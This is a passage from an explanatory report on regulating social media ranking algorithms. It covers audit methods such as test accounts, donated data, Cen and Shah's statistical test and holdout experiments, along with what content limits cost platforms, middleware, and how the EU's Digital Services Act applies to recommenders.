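| Those the user has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
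| Those the user had at the start | Can lock in tastes the user would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could have brought |
| All tastes the user might come to have, which must all prefer the feed to no system | May rule out every recommendation |

The fourth option is the most natural basis for regulation, but nobody can observe how a particular person would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method approximates this with random recommendations. On a platform with billions of posts, most of a random feed would be in the wrong language or of no interest, and few people would read it for long. A chronological feed is more realistic, but long-standing users' follow lists already reflect past recommendations.

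*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser rule, "bounded influence", which would limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a reference path. The right path would depend on the person's culture and stage of development. A twelve-year-old's interests change quickly even without a recommender, so a limit designed for adults might flag ordinary growing up. The rule allows preferences to change, but someone still has to choose the reference path and the limit.

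Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions they are better off doing so, even though they see less content. A platform that recorded only engagement might mistake this resistance for a loss of interest and try harder to win them back.

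Legislators could avoid part of the problem by limiting particular changes in preferences instead of preference change in general. For example, a rule might require that, after six months, teenagers who initially had little interest in dieting videos are not watching many more of them than similar teenagers in a holdout group whose recommendations don't use profiling. Such a rule still assumes that a growing interest in these videos is bad for teenagers, but that assumption is much easier to defend than an official view of how their political opinions should develop.

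## Checking whether a platform complies

A rule about teenagers' growing interest in dieting videos is much harder to check than the removal of a particular post, which anyone with the link can confirm. An auditor, someone outside the ranking team who tests whether the system meets a stated rule, would have to know what thousands of teenagers saw over six months and what they would have watched with a different feed. Every feed is different, and the ranker keeps changing. YouTube, for example, typically recalculates some of its weights every day. Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* observes that personalisation makes it hard for outsiders to tell even which post on a platform has spread most widely.

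### Documents and code

Reading the code works best for rules about how a ranker is built. If a law forbids using viewing time as an input, an engineer with access to the running system can trace every input and look for it. Someone with only a published copy can't be sure the platform complies, because the copy may be out of date or, like X's, incomplete.

Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, doubted that publishing code would help much, because there is a lot of it, it is hard to interpret, and it may reveal nothing about what happens to users. Some laws require platforms to disclose the main "parameters" of a recommender, but Stray was unsure what that term means or what anyone could do with the information.

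A log of changes may be more useful. Stray suggested that platforms explain each major change they make to the ranker, and the data behind the change. If an auditor read in the log that a team had launched a new version because it raised viewing time, they would know that the company was still maximising viewing time, even if the ranker's formula didn't include it.

For some rules, an auditor has to look inside the company. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's privacy regulators, state that a platform should stop collecting data to profile people while they have the non-profiled feed switched on. A platform that ignored this could show them the same feed as one that complied.

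### Test accounts

Auditors can also create accounts, make them behave in a set way and record what the ranker shows them. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that would use reinforcement learning to find the quickest way to steer a feed towards a chosen topic and mood, such as sad videos about mental health.

For each video, the program transcribes the sound, adds the written description and has a language model score the text from 0 to 1 for topic and for negative mood. It then likes, watches, bookmarks, reposts or skips the video, and gets a reward based on the next one:

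reward = 1 − (distance from the target) / √2

The target is a score of 1 for both topic and mood. The reward is 1 minus the video's distance from that target as a fraction of √2, the greatest possible distance. A video that scores 0.6 for topic and 0.2 for mood earns a reward of 0.37, and one that scores 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.84. Over thousands of videos, the program would learn which actions bring the feed closest to the target.

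On TikTok, Le and colleagues replaced this learning process with a fixed rule, because a thousand videos would have taken at least eight hours and TikTok's bot detection interfered. The account liked every video that matched the target and skipped the rest, for at least 100 videos and until four of the last ten matched. It then scrolled through 50 more without reacting. A control account scrolled through 200 videos without liking any.

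| Target | Matching videos, compared with the control account |
|---|---|
| Pets | About 3 times as many |
| Sports | About twice as many |
| Sad videos on any topic | No clear difference |
| Sad videos about mental health | Twice as many after 125 videos, rising to 3 times |

A user can steer TikTok's ranker towards distressing videos about mental health within an hour or two, just by liking them. TikTok kept recommending these videos after the test account stopped liking anything. A regulator could use such a test to show that a platform had broken a rule against ever recommending a certain kind of video to a 14-year-old.

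The test is much weaker evidence about ordinary users. Hardly anyone likes every sad video about mental health and skips everything else, so the results can't show how many teenagers end up with such a feed. Le and colleagues also ran each test only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary by chance. Their software identified mental health videos with 81% accuracy, but it often failed to recognise videos posted under hashtags for eating disorders and self-harm, the topics regulators care about most. Sad videos also aren't necessarily harmful. In one of the paper's examples, someone describes how hard it was to recover from an eating disorder without support from family and friends.

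Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying one viewing history to several accounts would help auditors measure how much recommendations vary by chance. Auditors would still need data from real people to know which behaviour to imitate.

### Donated data

Volunteers can give researchers a copy of their own records or install software that records their feeds. Le and colleagues cite a study in which 347 TikTok users donated their data. A later analysis of those records estimated that TikTok had chosen 30% to 50% of the videos because of the user's past behaviour.

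Donated data cover real feeds, but donors volunteer, and there are rarely enough of them to detect harm to a small minority. Suppose a law allows no more than 1% of users to see over 30 hostile posts per 100, and on one platform the true figure is 2%. Among 347 donors, about seven would see more than 30. But a platform with a true figure of exactly 1% would produce seven or more about 6% of the time, so the regulator would have a weak case. In a random sample of 10,000 feeds from the company's own records, about 200 users would see more than 30, instead of the 100 expected at the legal limit, and chance could not explain a difference that large.

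### Cen and Shah's test

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a four-step audit that requires neither the platform's code nor its users' records. It applies to rules that compare a person's feed with a counterfactual one, the feed they would have got if one thing about them had been different. For example, a rule might forbid showing a girl more dieting videos than a boy with the same history.

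1. The regulator specifies pairs of user profiles that should lead to similar feeds.
2. The auditor submits both profiles to the ranker and gets back two feeds of m posts each.
3. The auditor estimates what each feed would lead a reader to believe. Cen and Shah use the most gullible reader possible, whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as they can. If the two feeds would leave even this reader with similar beliefs, they should do the same for everyone else.
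4. The platform fails if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

When the estimates are single numbers, a and b, the platform fails if

(a − b)² × I > 2χ²/m

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one post reveals about the number being estimated. The value of χ² depends on how many false alarms the regulator will accept, and is 3.84 for a false alarm rate of 5%. If a is a share of posts, I is 1/(a(1 − a)). The auditor calculates I for each of the two feeds, and the platform has to pass the test with both values.

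If each feed has 100 posts, the threshold is 0.077. Suppose dieting videos make up 30% of the boy's feed and 45% of the girl's. Using the boy's figure for I, the left side is 0.107 and the platform fails. If the girl's share is 40%, the left side is 0.048 and the platform passes. With 1,000 posts in each feed, the threshold falls to 0.0077, and the platform would fail even if the girl's share were 35%. Longer feeds therefore make the rule stricter, and a legislator would have to decide how large a difference matters. A regulator who tested 100 pairs would also have to allow for false alarms, because at a 5% false alarm rate, a platform that treated every pair equally would still fail about five tests.

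Cen and Shah argue that a platform can pass such an audit without much loss to its own objective. Each post in a more varied feed reveals less, so I is smaller and the platform can pass without changing the averages. They prove that the loss can fall to zero, but only under special conditions that let the platform add enough variety without hurting its objective. They see this as a reason for platforms to show more diverse content.

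The same property also creates a loophole. Suppose software scores each political post from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and the average post in one user's feed is one point to the right of the average in the other's. If the posts follow a bell curve, I is one divided by the variance. With a standard deviation of 2, the left side is 0.25 and the platform fails, but with a standard deviation of 4 it is 0.0625 and the platform passes. The platform could raise the standard deviation by adding extreme posts from both sides to both feeds, without narrowing the one-point gap.

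The guarantees depend on assumptions that real feeds don't fully meet. The posts in a feed have to be independent draws from one distribution, but X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The distribution has to belong to a standard mathematical family, and the results are exact only in the limit of infinitely long feeds. The paper includes no trial on a real or simulated platform.

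The result also depends on which profiles the auditor compares. If the auditor changes only the recorded gender and leaves the list of followed accounts alone, a ranker that infers gender from that list will return two similar feeds and pass. If the auditor changes the list too, the feeds may differ because the two users have different interests.

Later versions of the test compare a person's feed with a reference feed instead of another person's. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), Cen, Mądry and Shah use a reference feed that depends on the user's own choices. The method in Huleihel and Refael's *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) also works from outside the platform, and it can continue while the platform changes its algorithm. Both methods require somebody to choose the reference feed.

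### No neutral feed

Stray argues that no way of ordering posts is neutral. A bill in the US Congress would have let platforms keep their legal immunity if they sorted posts by time, by average rating, alphabetically, at random or by a measure such as views. These methods would produce very different feeds, and even sorting by time involves choices. In an example Stray quotes from the legal scholar Daphne Keller, 50 people share the same post, and the platform has to decide whether their followers should see it 50 times or once.

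A ban on "amplifying" hostile posts therefore has no definite meaning until the law names a baseline. Twitter could define one because it had kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on the chronological feed when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016. A 2022 study that Stray cites used this group to calculate

amplification = reach among users with the ranked feed / reach among users with the chronological feed

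where reach is the share of each group that sees the posts. Suppose one party's posts reach 30% of people with the ranked feed and 20% of people with the chronological one. The ranker amplifies the party by a factor of 1.5. If the same posts would reach 40% of people in a feed sorted by popularity, then compared with that feed the ranker cuts the party's reach by a quarter. YouTube and Spotify don't even have an obvious chronological version to compare with.

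Legislators can avoid choosing a baseline by limiting what a feed contains. For example, a cap of ten dieting videos in every 100 has a clear meaning without one. If they want a comparison, they should name the baseline feed and the group of users, and treat that choice as political.

### Company experiments and holdouts

Only an experiment can reliably separate a ranker's effect on people from what they would have done anyway, and platforms run experiments all the time. Stray cites Facebook's Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts. Teenagers had said in focus groups that the counts made them anxious, but when the company tested the change, it found no improvement in overall well-being. A regulator who relied on the focus groups might have required platforms to hide the counts.

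Companies resist sharing internal data. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the three companies are contesting Ofcom's demands for data, which X called the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Stray also warns that compulsory disclosure could discourage companies from asking hard questions. For example, a company's safest course is to stop studying teenagers' body image if a regulator can demand every study of it.

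A law could remove that option by requiring year-long holdouts, as *Better Feeds* proposes, and specifying which feed the holdout group gets. Before the year began, somebody would have to decide what to measure, how to measure it and what result would count as a breach. Stray thinks these decisions would differ for social media, news, music and shopping, and sees no consensus on any of the decisions.

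Whether a platform complies with a rule can depend on which outcome the rule measures. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook, for example, found an effect on exposure to uncivil posts but not on polarisation. Edelson (2023), in *After the Meta 2020 US Elections Research Partnership*, noted the same pattern in all three of the Meta election experiments that altered people's recommendations.

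Holdouts also have to be large. A regulator would need survey answers from about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the average drop in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. On a platform with 100 million users, a 1% holdout contains a million people, so about one in 46 would have to answer. Smaller platforms might need to hold out a much larger share of their users, or might need a rule based on behaviour they can record without a survey.

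Like the field experiments, a holdout would miss the main ranker's influence on what authors post. The company could also neglect the alternative feed and let it fill with spam, which would make the main feed look good by comparison. The regulator would therefore need both to check that the assignment was random and to set a minimum standard for the alternative feed.

### Researchers' access under the DSA

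Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers a right to some of this evidence. They can request public data directly from the largest platforms, and non-public data through a national regulator. To get non-public data, they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on these requests. This is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

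The portal for data requests opened on October 28, 2025. Two computer scientists and a lawyer applied that day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) recounts that the Irish regulator rejected their application in February on five of seven grounds. It found, for example, that they had not justified the data they wanted in enough detail or shown that they could keep it secure. It also found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. The applicants concluded that an application is a legal procedure and requires a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

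Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had been approved by mid-September, according to the notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but these were still so superficial that applicants had to guess what to ask for. Researchers had also asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments.

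Enforcement based on public data has gone further, with the Commission fining X and accepting commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. But no one can tell from public data what a ranker showed to whom. Even if regulators start approving requests for internal data, the procedure suits one-off studies better than continuous checks. The decision on the TikTok request took about 80 working days, and researchers have to apply separately for each platform, while a ranker can change every day.

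Outside Europe, researchers have mostly lost access to platform data. Twitter ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, subject to court approval. Boutopoulou (2026) asks in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* who will be able to independently check whether such measures work.

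### Ways to pass without complying

A platform that can recognise a test can behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. TikTok's bot detection interfered with Le and colleagues' accounts, so a platform can identify at least some testers and could show them a milder feed, though there is no sign that TikTok did this. An auditor who submits profiles to a ranker, as in Cen and Shah's test, also has to trust that the company has provided the same ranker its users get. The best protection is to compare the test results with feeds donated by people with similar histories. If the real feeds contain twice as many dieting videos as the test feeds, the company needs to explain why. Platforms may also sue auditors who use their own accounts, so Mozilla wants the law to protect them.

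A company can also move a forbidden objective to a part of the system that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a law bans any weight on predicted comments in the ranking formula, and a platform has a pool of 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them hostile. If the candidate search picks the 1,000 posts most likely to draw comments, and 400 of those are hostile, the ranker will choose from a shortlist that is 40% hostile, compared with 10% of the pool, even if it gives predicted comments no weight. An audit of the formula alone wouldn't detect this. An auditor would also have to compare the shortlist with the pool, and examine notifications and the criteria the company uses to choose between versions of its ranker.

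The easiest way for a platform to pass is to choose a measure that makes it look good. Stray mentions a technical standard with about 1,000 measures of well-being. If a ranker affected none of them, an experiment would still show statistically significant improvements in about 25 by chance, and a company could publish those. Committing to a measure in advance prevents this.

Totals can mislead too. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. In its 2026 assessment, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, could not tell what share of all AI-generated videos this was. They also note that these documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Outside auditors can still be blunt, as when Pornhub's auditor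 rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeated rating suggests that a bad audit doesn't change a company's behaviour unless a regulator acts on it.

### Rules on design and rules on outcomes

How easily an auditor can check a rule depends largely on whether the rule concerns the ranker's design, the feed it produces or the effect on users.

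| Rule | Evidence an auditor needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No use of viewing time | Access to the running system and the log of changes | Other data can replace it |
| A comment counts at most twice as much as a like | Current weights | Related actions and the candidate search |
| At most ten dieting videos in any 100 shown to a teenager | A random sample of feeds from the company's records | Agreeing on what a dieting video is |
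| No greater rise in teenagers' interest in dieting videos than in a holdout | A holdout lasting months | Size, spillovers and the choice of threshold |

Someone with full access to a platform's systems can check design rules fairly easily, but this is nearly impossible for anyone else. A company can also fully comply with these rules without reducing the harm. A rule on outcomes makes that harder because it applies no matter which part of the system caused the result. But the verdict comes months later, after the ranker has changed, and the company can dispute the measurement at every step.

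Limits on what the feed contains are the most practical to enforce because the auditor only has to count what the company showed, without interpreting code or working out what caused what. The company would have to keep complete records, and the regulator would have to choose the sample and check it against feeds donated by users. Comparison with a holdout group, whose feeds are not capped, could then show whether a cap of ten dieting videos helps teenagers, and the regulator could adjust the number without having to prove that the company had harmed anyone.

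## What the constraints cost a platform

An audit can show that a feed breaks a limit, but how hard a company works to stay within the limit depends partly on what compliance costs. For a company like Meta, the cost is mainly lost advertising revenue. Advertising brought in 96.69% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026).

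### From attention to revenue

Advertisers commonly pay for every thousand times an ad appears on someone's screen, so

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per thousand ads / 1,000

The ranker mainly affects the first two terms. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that put the price of a thousand ads in the US in 2022 at about $6.72 on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. At that Facebook price, if a million Americans each see 20 ads a day, Facebook earns about $134,400 a day.

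Removing a few posts barely changes this, because the ranker has plenty of substitutes. If it loses a post that scores 0.88, the next one may score 0.87. But a ceiling on hostile posts applies to every session, and the ranker has to fill the freed slots with other kinds of posts that hold attention less well. In the more realistic version of the earlier example, a ceiling of 20 hostile posts in 100 reduced engagement by 8%. If ad views fell by the same proportion, Facebook would lose about $10,750 a day on those million users, or $3.9 million a year. A ceiling that the feed already meets has a shadow price of zero, so it doesn't reduce engagement.

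The company could make up the loss by showing more ads per minute, but people may then use the app less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, cites an experiment with the number of ads at the music service Pandora. The effects of changing that number could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

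### The price of a less toxic feed

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured what a platform loses when users see less toxic content, using a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, recorded their normal use for two weeks, and then hid toxic content for about half of them for six weeks. The extension hid any text that a classifier scored above 0.3, roughly the level at which three in ten people would call it toxic. This removed 7% of posts and comments and cut average toxicity by 73%.

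| Outcome | Change when toxic text was hidden |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts and comments on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts and comments on Twitter | −25% |

These figures come from the January 2025 draft. In their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report less time on the platform, fewer ad views, less toxic posting and a shift to other platforms. At 2022 prices, the lost Facebook ads were worth about 1.5 cents per user per day. If 100 million users all reacted the same way, a platform would lose about $1.5 million a day. The loss on Twitter was under a tenth of a cent per user.

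A platform that set its own limit might lose less engagement. Facebook's ranker had no data on which posts the extension had hidden, so it couldn't select the most engaging civil posts to replace them. The extension also hid harmless replies along with the toxic comments above them. Engagement didn't change significantly in the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile political posts down the feed instead of hiding them. Most participants in the toxicity experiment were heavy desktop users recruited through ads on Twitter, so other people may react differently.

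Lower engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones. The researchers found no such difference for posts that were merely profane.

Cruder limits can reduce use of a platform far more. Kalra (2025) ran an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, replacing the ranked feed with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but use of the app fell by 35%. The browser extension removed much more toxicity with a much smaller drop in time spent, although the two studies measured toxicity differently. Chronological feeds also reduce time spent. A company that has to meet a ceiling on hostile posts can look for the method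 that hurts its business least, whereas a ban on using personal data makes it lose useful recommendations along with harmful ones.

### When a limit pays for itself

Some limits reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. When Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

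Facebook also ran the opposite experiment, switching off some of the ranker's quality measures for a test group. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The measures against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts made the biggest difference.

Sigerson and colleagues report that such reversals are rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve pricing, aggressive charging in games, and changes to content quality, and many ranking constraints would change content quality.

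Companies can easily miss these exceptions, because most of their experiments last two weeks or less. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. For example, a limit might immediately cut time per user by 2% and eventually raise the number of daily users by 3%. If the gain builds up at that rate, a company that decided after two weeks would reject a profitable limit, because total viewing time would be down 1.2%. Viewing time would break even after about 50 days and be up 0.6% after three months.

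The size of a change to the feed is a poor guide to its effect on the platform. In the experiment with celebrity videos about bedtime, Luo and colleagues estimate that the campaign altered at most one in 400 recommendations, yet total use rose by about 2%.

Limits are most likely to pay for themselves when they remove content that eventually drives users away, such as clickbait. They can also pay for themselves when the existing ranker is not very good. All but one of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested appeared to increase time on X, and they conclude that platforms don't always face a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. Meta's use of survey answers to rank Reels increased engagement and retention and slightly reduced violations of its rules.

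A platform's self-interest offers little protection to users who keep coming back to something that harms them, as they can in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. For example, a teenager who watches dieting videos every night may look like a loyal customer to the platform. Self-interest also does not protect people who are attacked in posts that users enjoy.

### Two platforms and one limit

A limit can be profitable if every platform adopts it but lose money for a platform that adopts it alone. Suppose two platforms each have 100 users and earn $1 from each user, and the limit reduces revenue per user to $0.97. If both adopt it, each gains five users who would otherwise have given up social media, and its revenue rises from $100 to $101.85. If only one adopts it, ten of its users move to the other platform, and its revenue falls to $87.30.

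| | B has no limit | B adopts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A has no limit | A $100, B $100 | A $110, B $87.30 |
| A adopts the limit | A $87.30, B $110 | A $101.85, B $101.85 |

Both platforms would be better off if both adopted the limit than if neither did. But once A has adopted it, B can earn $110 by staying out, so a promise between them wouldn't hold and they would need an enforced rule. If only one user moved instead of ten, B would earn $101 by staying out, less than the $101.85 it would earn by adopting the limit too. A credible promise would then be enough, though neither platform would want to go first, because it would earn only $96.03 while it was the only one with the limit.

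Participants in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' toxicity experiment spent more time on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. People switched to a chronological feed in the Meta election study also used other platforms more. But the toxicity experiment measured minutes, not closed accounts, and only the participants' own feeds changed. These experiments therefore can't show whether many users or only a few would leave a platform that changed everyone's feed.

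A limit could also attract users. Banchio and colleagues model a dominant platform and a smaller rival, where only some users consider a feed's harm when they choose a platform. In a simplified version, a platform earns $10 per user from a very harmful feed and $6 from a mild one, but the harmful feed drives away everyone who recognises the harm. If 70 of 100 users don't recognise it, the harmful feed earns $700 and the mild one, which keeps all 100, earns $600. If only 50 don't recognise it, the harmful feed earns $500, so the mild one is more profitable.

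In the full model, people who leave a dominant platform can make it worse for those who stay, because the platform no longer has to keep its most critical users. Limits on harmful content can also strengthen the dominant platform by giving its critical users less reason to leave. The model is purely theoretical, but it shows why encouraging competition isn't a reliable substitute for limits on ranking.

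Companies sometimes accept limits without waiting for their rivals. Facebook did so when it changed how it ranked political posts in 2021, and Cunningham and colleagues report that two other platforms at their workshop also had special ranking for civic and health posts. Meta reversed its change in January 2025, but it loosened its rules on political speech at the same time, so the reversal is weak evidence of pressure from competitors. It does show that a company can drop a voluntary limit whenever it chooses.

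### If a law banned ranking for engagement

A company can use a ranker to pursue objectives other than engagement. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists 16 objectives. One is independent advice, which the paper uses as a benchmark, and the other 15 can pull recommendations away from it.

| Type of objective | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more value from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
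| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on the company's other services; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

If a law banned ranking by engagement, a platform might rank by expected sales commissions instead. Ten Facebook ads at the 2022 price bring in just under 7 cents, while a video with a 2% chance of earning the platform a $4 commission brings in 8 cents on average. Ranking this way might show a teenager fewer arguments but more diet products.

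A platform can also sell prominence. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) describes how a platform can make paid placement more valuable by weakening the unpaid alternatives. On a social network, this could mean showing a shop's ordinary posts to fewer of its followers until the shop buys ads. Franck and Peitz also point out that the same ranking practice can serve different purposes, so a regulator can't easily tell which one a company is pursuing.

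Competition doesn't necessarily prevent biased recommendations. *Recommendation Power and Competition* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models two competing sellers and finds conditions under which both choose to give biased purchase recommendations. A ceiling on dieting videos would apply whether the platform recommended them to keep users' attention or to sell diet products, but it would also need to cover paid posts.

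### Letting other firms do the ranking

Another proposal for addressing the conflict of interest, often called middleware, would take ranking away from the company that sells the ads. The platform would store the posts, and users would choose among rankers from competing outside firms. This is technically possible on Bluesky, where outside researchers ran all three feeds in the experiment that Northwestern University describes.

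Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, simulated such a market with 600 users of the film site MovieLens. They exaggerated the taste for Westerns among the 10% who liked them and reduced it among the rest. At first, one mainstream recommender served everyone. They then added a second that offered only Westerns, and users could reconsider their choice of recommender every 30 days, for 60 rounds.

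Fans of Westerns got much better recommendations, whether they switched only when dissatisfied or tried both recommenders and kept the better one. Other users did slightly worse, probably because some of them tried the Western recommender. The supplier of Westerns tended to gain, while the mainstream suppliers lost viewers who previously had no alternative.

The simulation had only one niche, and users had to pick a film every day even if they liked none of the suggestions. The results suggest that letting people choose their ranker helps those with unusual tastes, but they don't show that it reduces harm, since someone who enjoys hostile posts could choose a ranker that supplies more of them.

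Funding is a serious problem. The recommenders in the simulation charged film suppliers 0.01 for each display and 0.10 for each click, and a real firm with the same business model would want to maximise clicks. It could charge users instead, but Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, found that people were willing to pay only 15 cents more for each extra dollar they stood to gain from a better algorithm. At that rate, a firm could charge only about 75 cents a month more for a ranker worth an extra $5 a month to a user. A law could give outside firms a share of the platform's advertising revenue, but they would then earn more when people saw more ads.

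Privacy is also a problem, because a ranker needs to read the posts it ranks. Stray and colleagues' extension collected 196 million items from participants' feeds. The participants had agreed to this, but one person's consent doesn't cover a friend whose private post appears in the feed. The platform could run the outside firm's software on its own servers so the posts never left them, but it would then control what data the software received.

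Few people may switch, since most already ignore the controls they have. Offering a choice can also have mixed effects. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all participants the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who accepted it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had no choice.

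The people who switched to middleware would probably be the ones most aware of the harm. If Banchio and colleagues are right, the platform would then have less reason to limit the default feed for everyone who stayed. Middleware would therefore work better alongside limits on the default feed than in place of them.

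## European and Chinese rules on ranking

The European Union and China have gone furthest in regulating ranking by law. The EU's main law on platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), mostly lets companies choose their own limits on ranking, and regulators judge whether they have done enough. China's rules are more specific and also require platforms to promote material the state approves of.

### What the DSA can compel

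Five articles of the DSA apply to ranking. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to comply with all five.

| Article | Who has to comply | What the company must do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | All but the smallest platforms | Explain the ranker's main parameters and any options for changing them | The whole ranking formula |
| 28 | All but the smallest platforms open to minors | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | How to do so |
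| 34 | The largest platforms | Assess the risks the service creates, including through its ranker | How to measure them |
| 35 | The largest platforms | Reduce those risks by effective means | Which means, unless the Commission finds them inadequate |
| 38 | The largest platforms | Offer a version of each recommender without profiling | The default, and how good the alternative is |

Under Article 27, a platform has to name in its terms of service the criteria that matter most to the ranker and give reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't have to publish the weights. In the earlier example of three posts, the hostile post ties with the family photo when a comment counts twice as much as a like, and scores much higher when a comment counts ten times as much. "Comments count for more than likes" would accurately describe both rankings. A platform that offers several ways of ordering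 the feed must let users switch between them from the feed itself, but only Article 38 requires it to offer a particular one.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to society at least once a year. These include risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse, public health and minors, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). Platforms have to consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each risk, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it. The law lists changing the ranker as one such measure.

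Because safeguards must be effective, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can challenge a ranking method that no law forbids, such as ranking by viewing time. It can argue that the ranker creates a risk and that the company's safeguards don't reduce it enough. But a company can't tell in advance how many dieting videos in a row are too many, and the Commission has to build a separate case against each platform. If it wins, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

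Article 28 is just as open-ended, but the European Commission issued guidelines on applying it in July 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that, under the guidelines, platforms should not design rankers to process minors' implicit signals unless this is in the child's best interests, and should rely more on surveys and chosen topics. The legal scholar Stephan Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the guidelines aren't binding. A platform could keep using viewing time and argue that it protects minors in some other way.

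### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Private groups can also enforce parts of the DSA in national courts, as Bits of Freedom did when Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. The Amsterdam court issued its order in October 2025, a few weeks before a Dutch general election, using a fast procedure for urgent cases (summary proceedings). The judge held that a choice that doesn't last defeats the DSA's aim of giving people control over what they see. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million, a cap that the appeal court later doubled.

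The case moved quickly partly because the breach was easy to demonstrate. Anyone could choose the non-profiled feed, close the app, reopen it and see which feed appeared. A claim that the ranker shows too many similar videos would require evidence about thousands of feeds, and a judge in summary proceedings would have trouble assessing it.

The order covers only users in the Netherlands, and Meta's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court leaves the legal question open. That court reviews only points of law. It could ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the DSA, and the answer would apply in every member state. For now, a user in Germany or Spain who wants the same protection has to rely on Meta, a regulator or another lawsuit.

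### Three sets of findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on February 19, 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding*. The subjects of the investigation included addictive design, age checks and the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings.

| Date | Subject | Changes the Commission sought |
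|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender |
| July 24 | Minors' accounts | Restrict who can see minors' posts by default and stop recommending those posts to other users |
| November 6 | Rabbit holes | Rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, improve user controls and test the ranker regularly |

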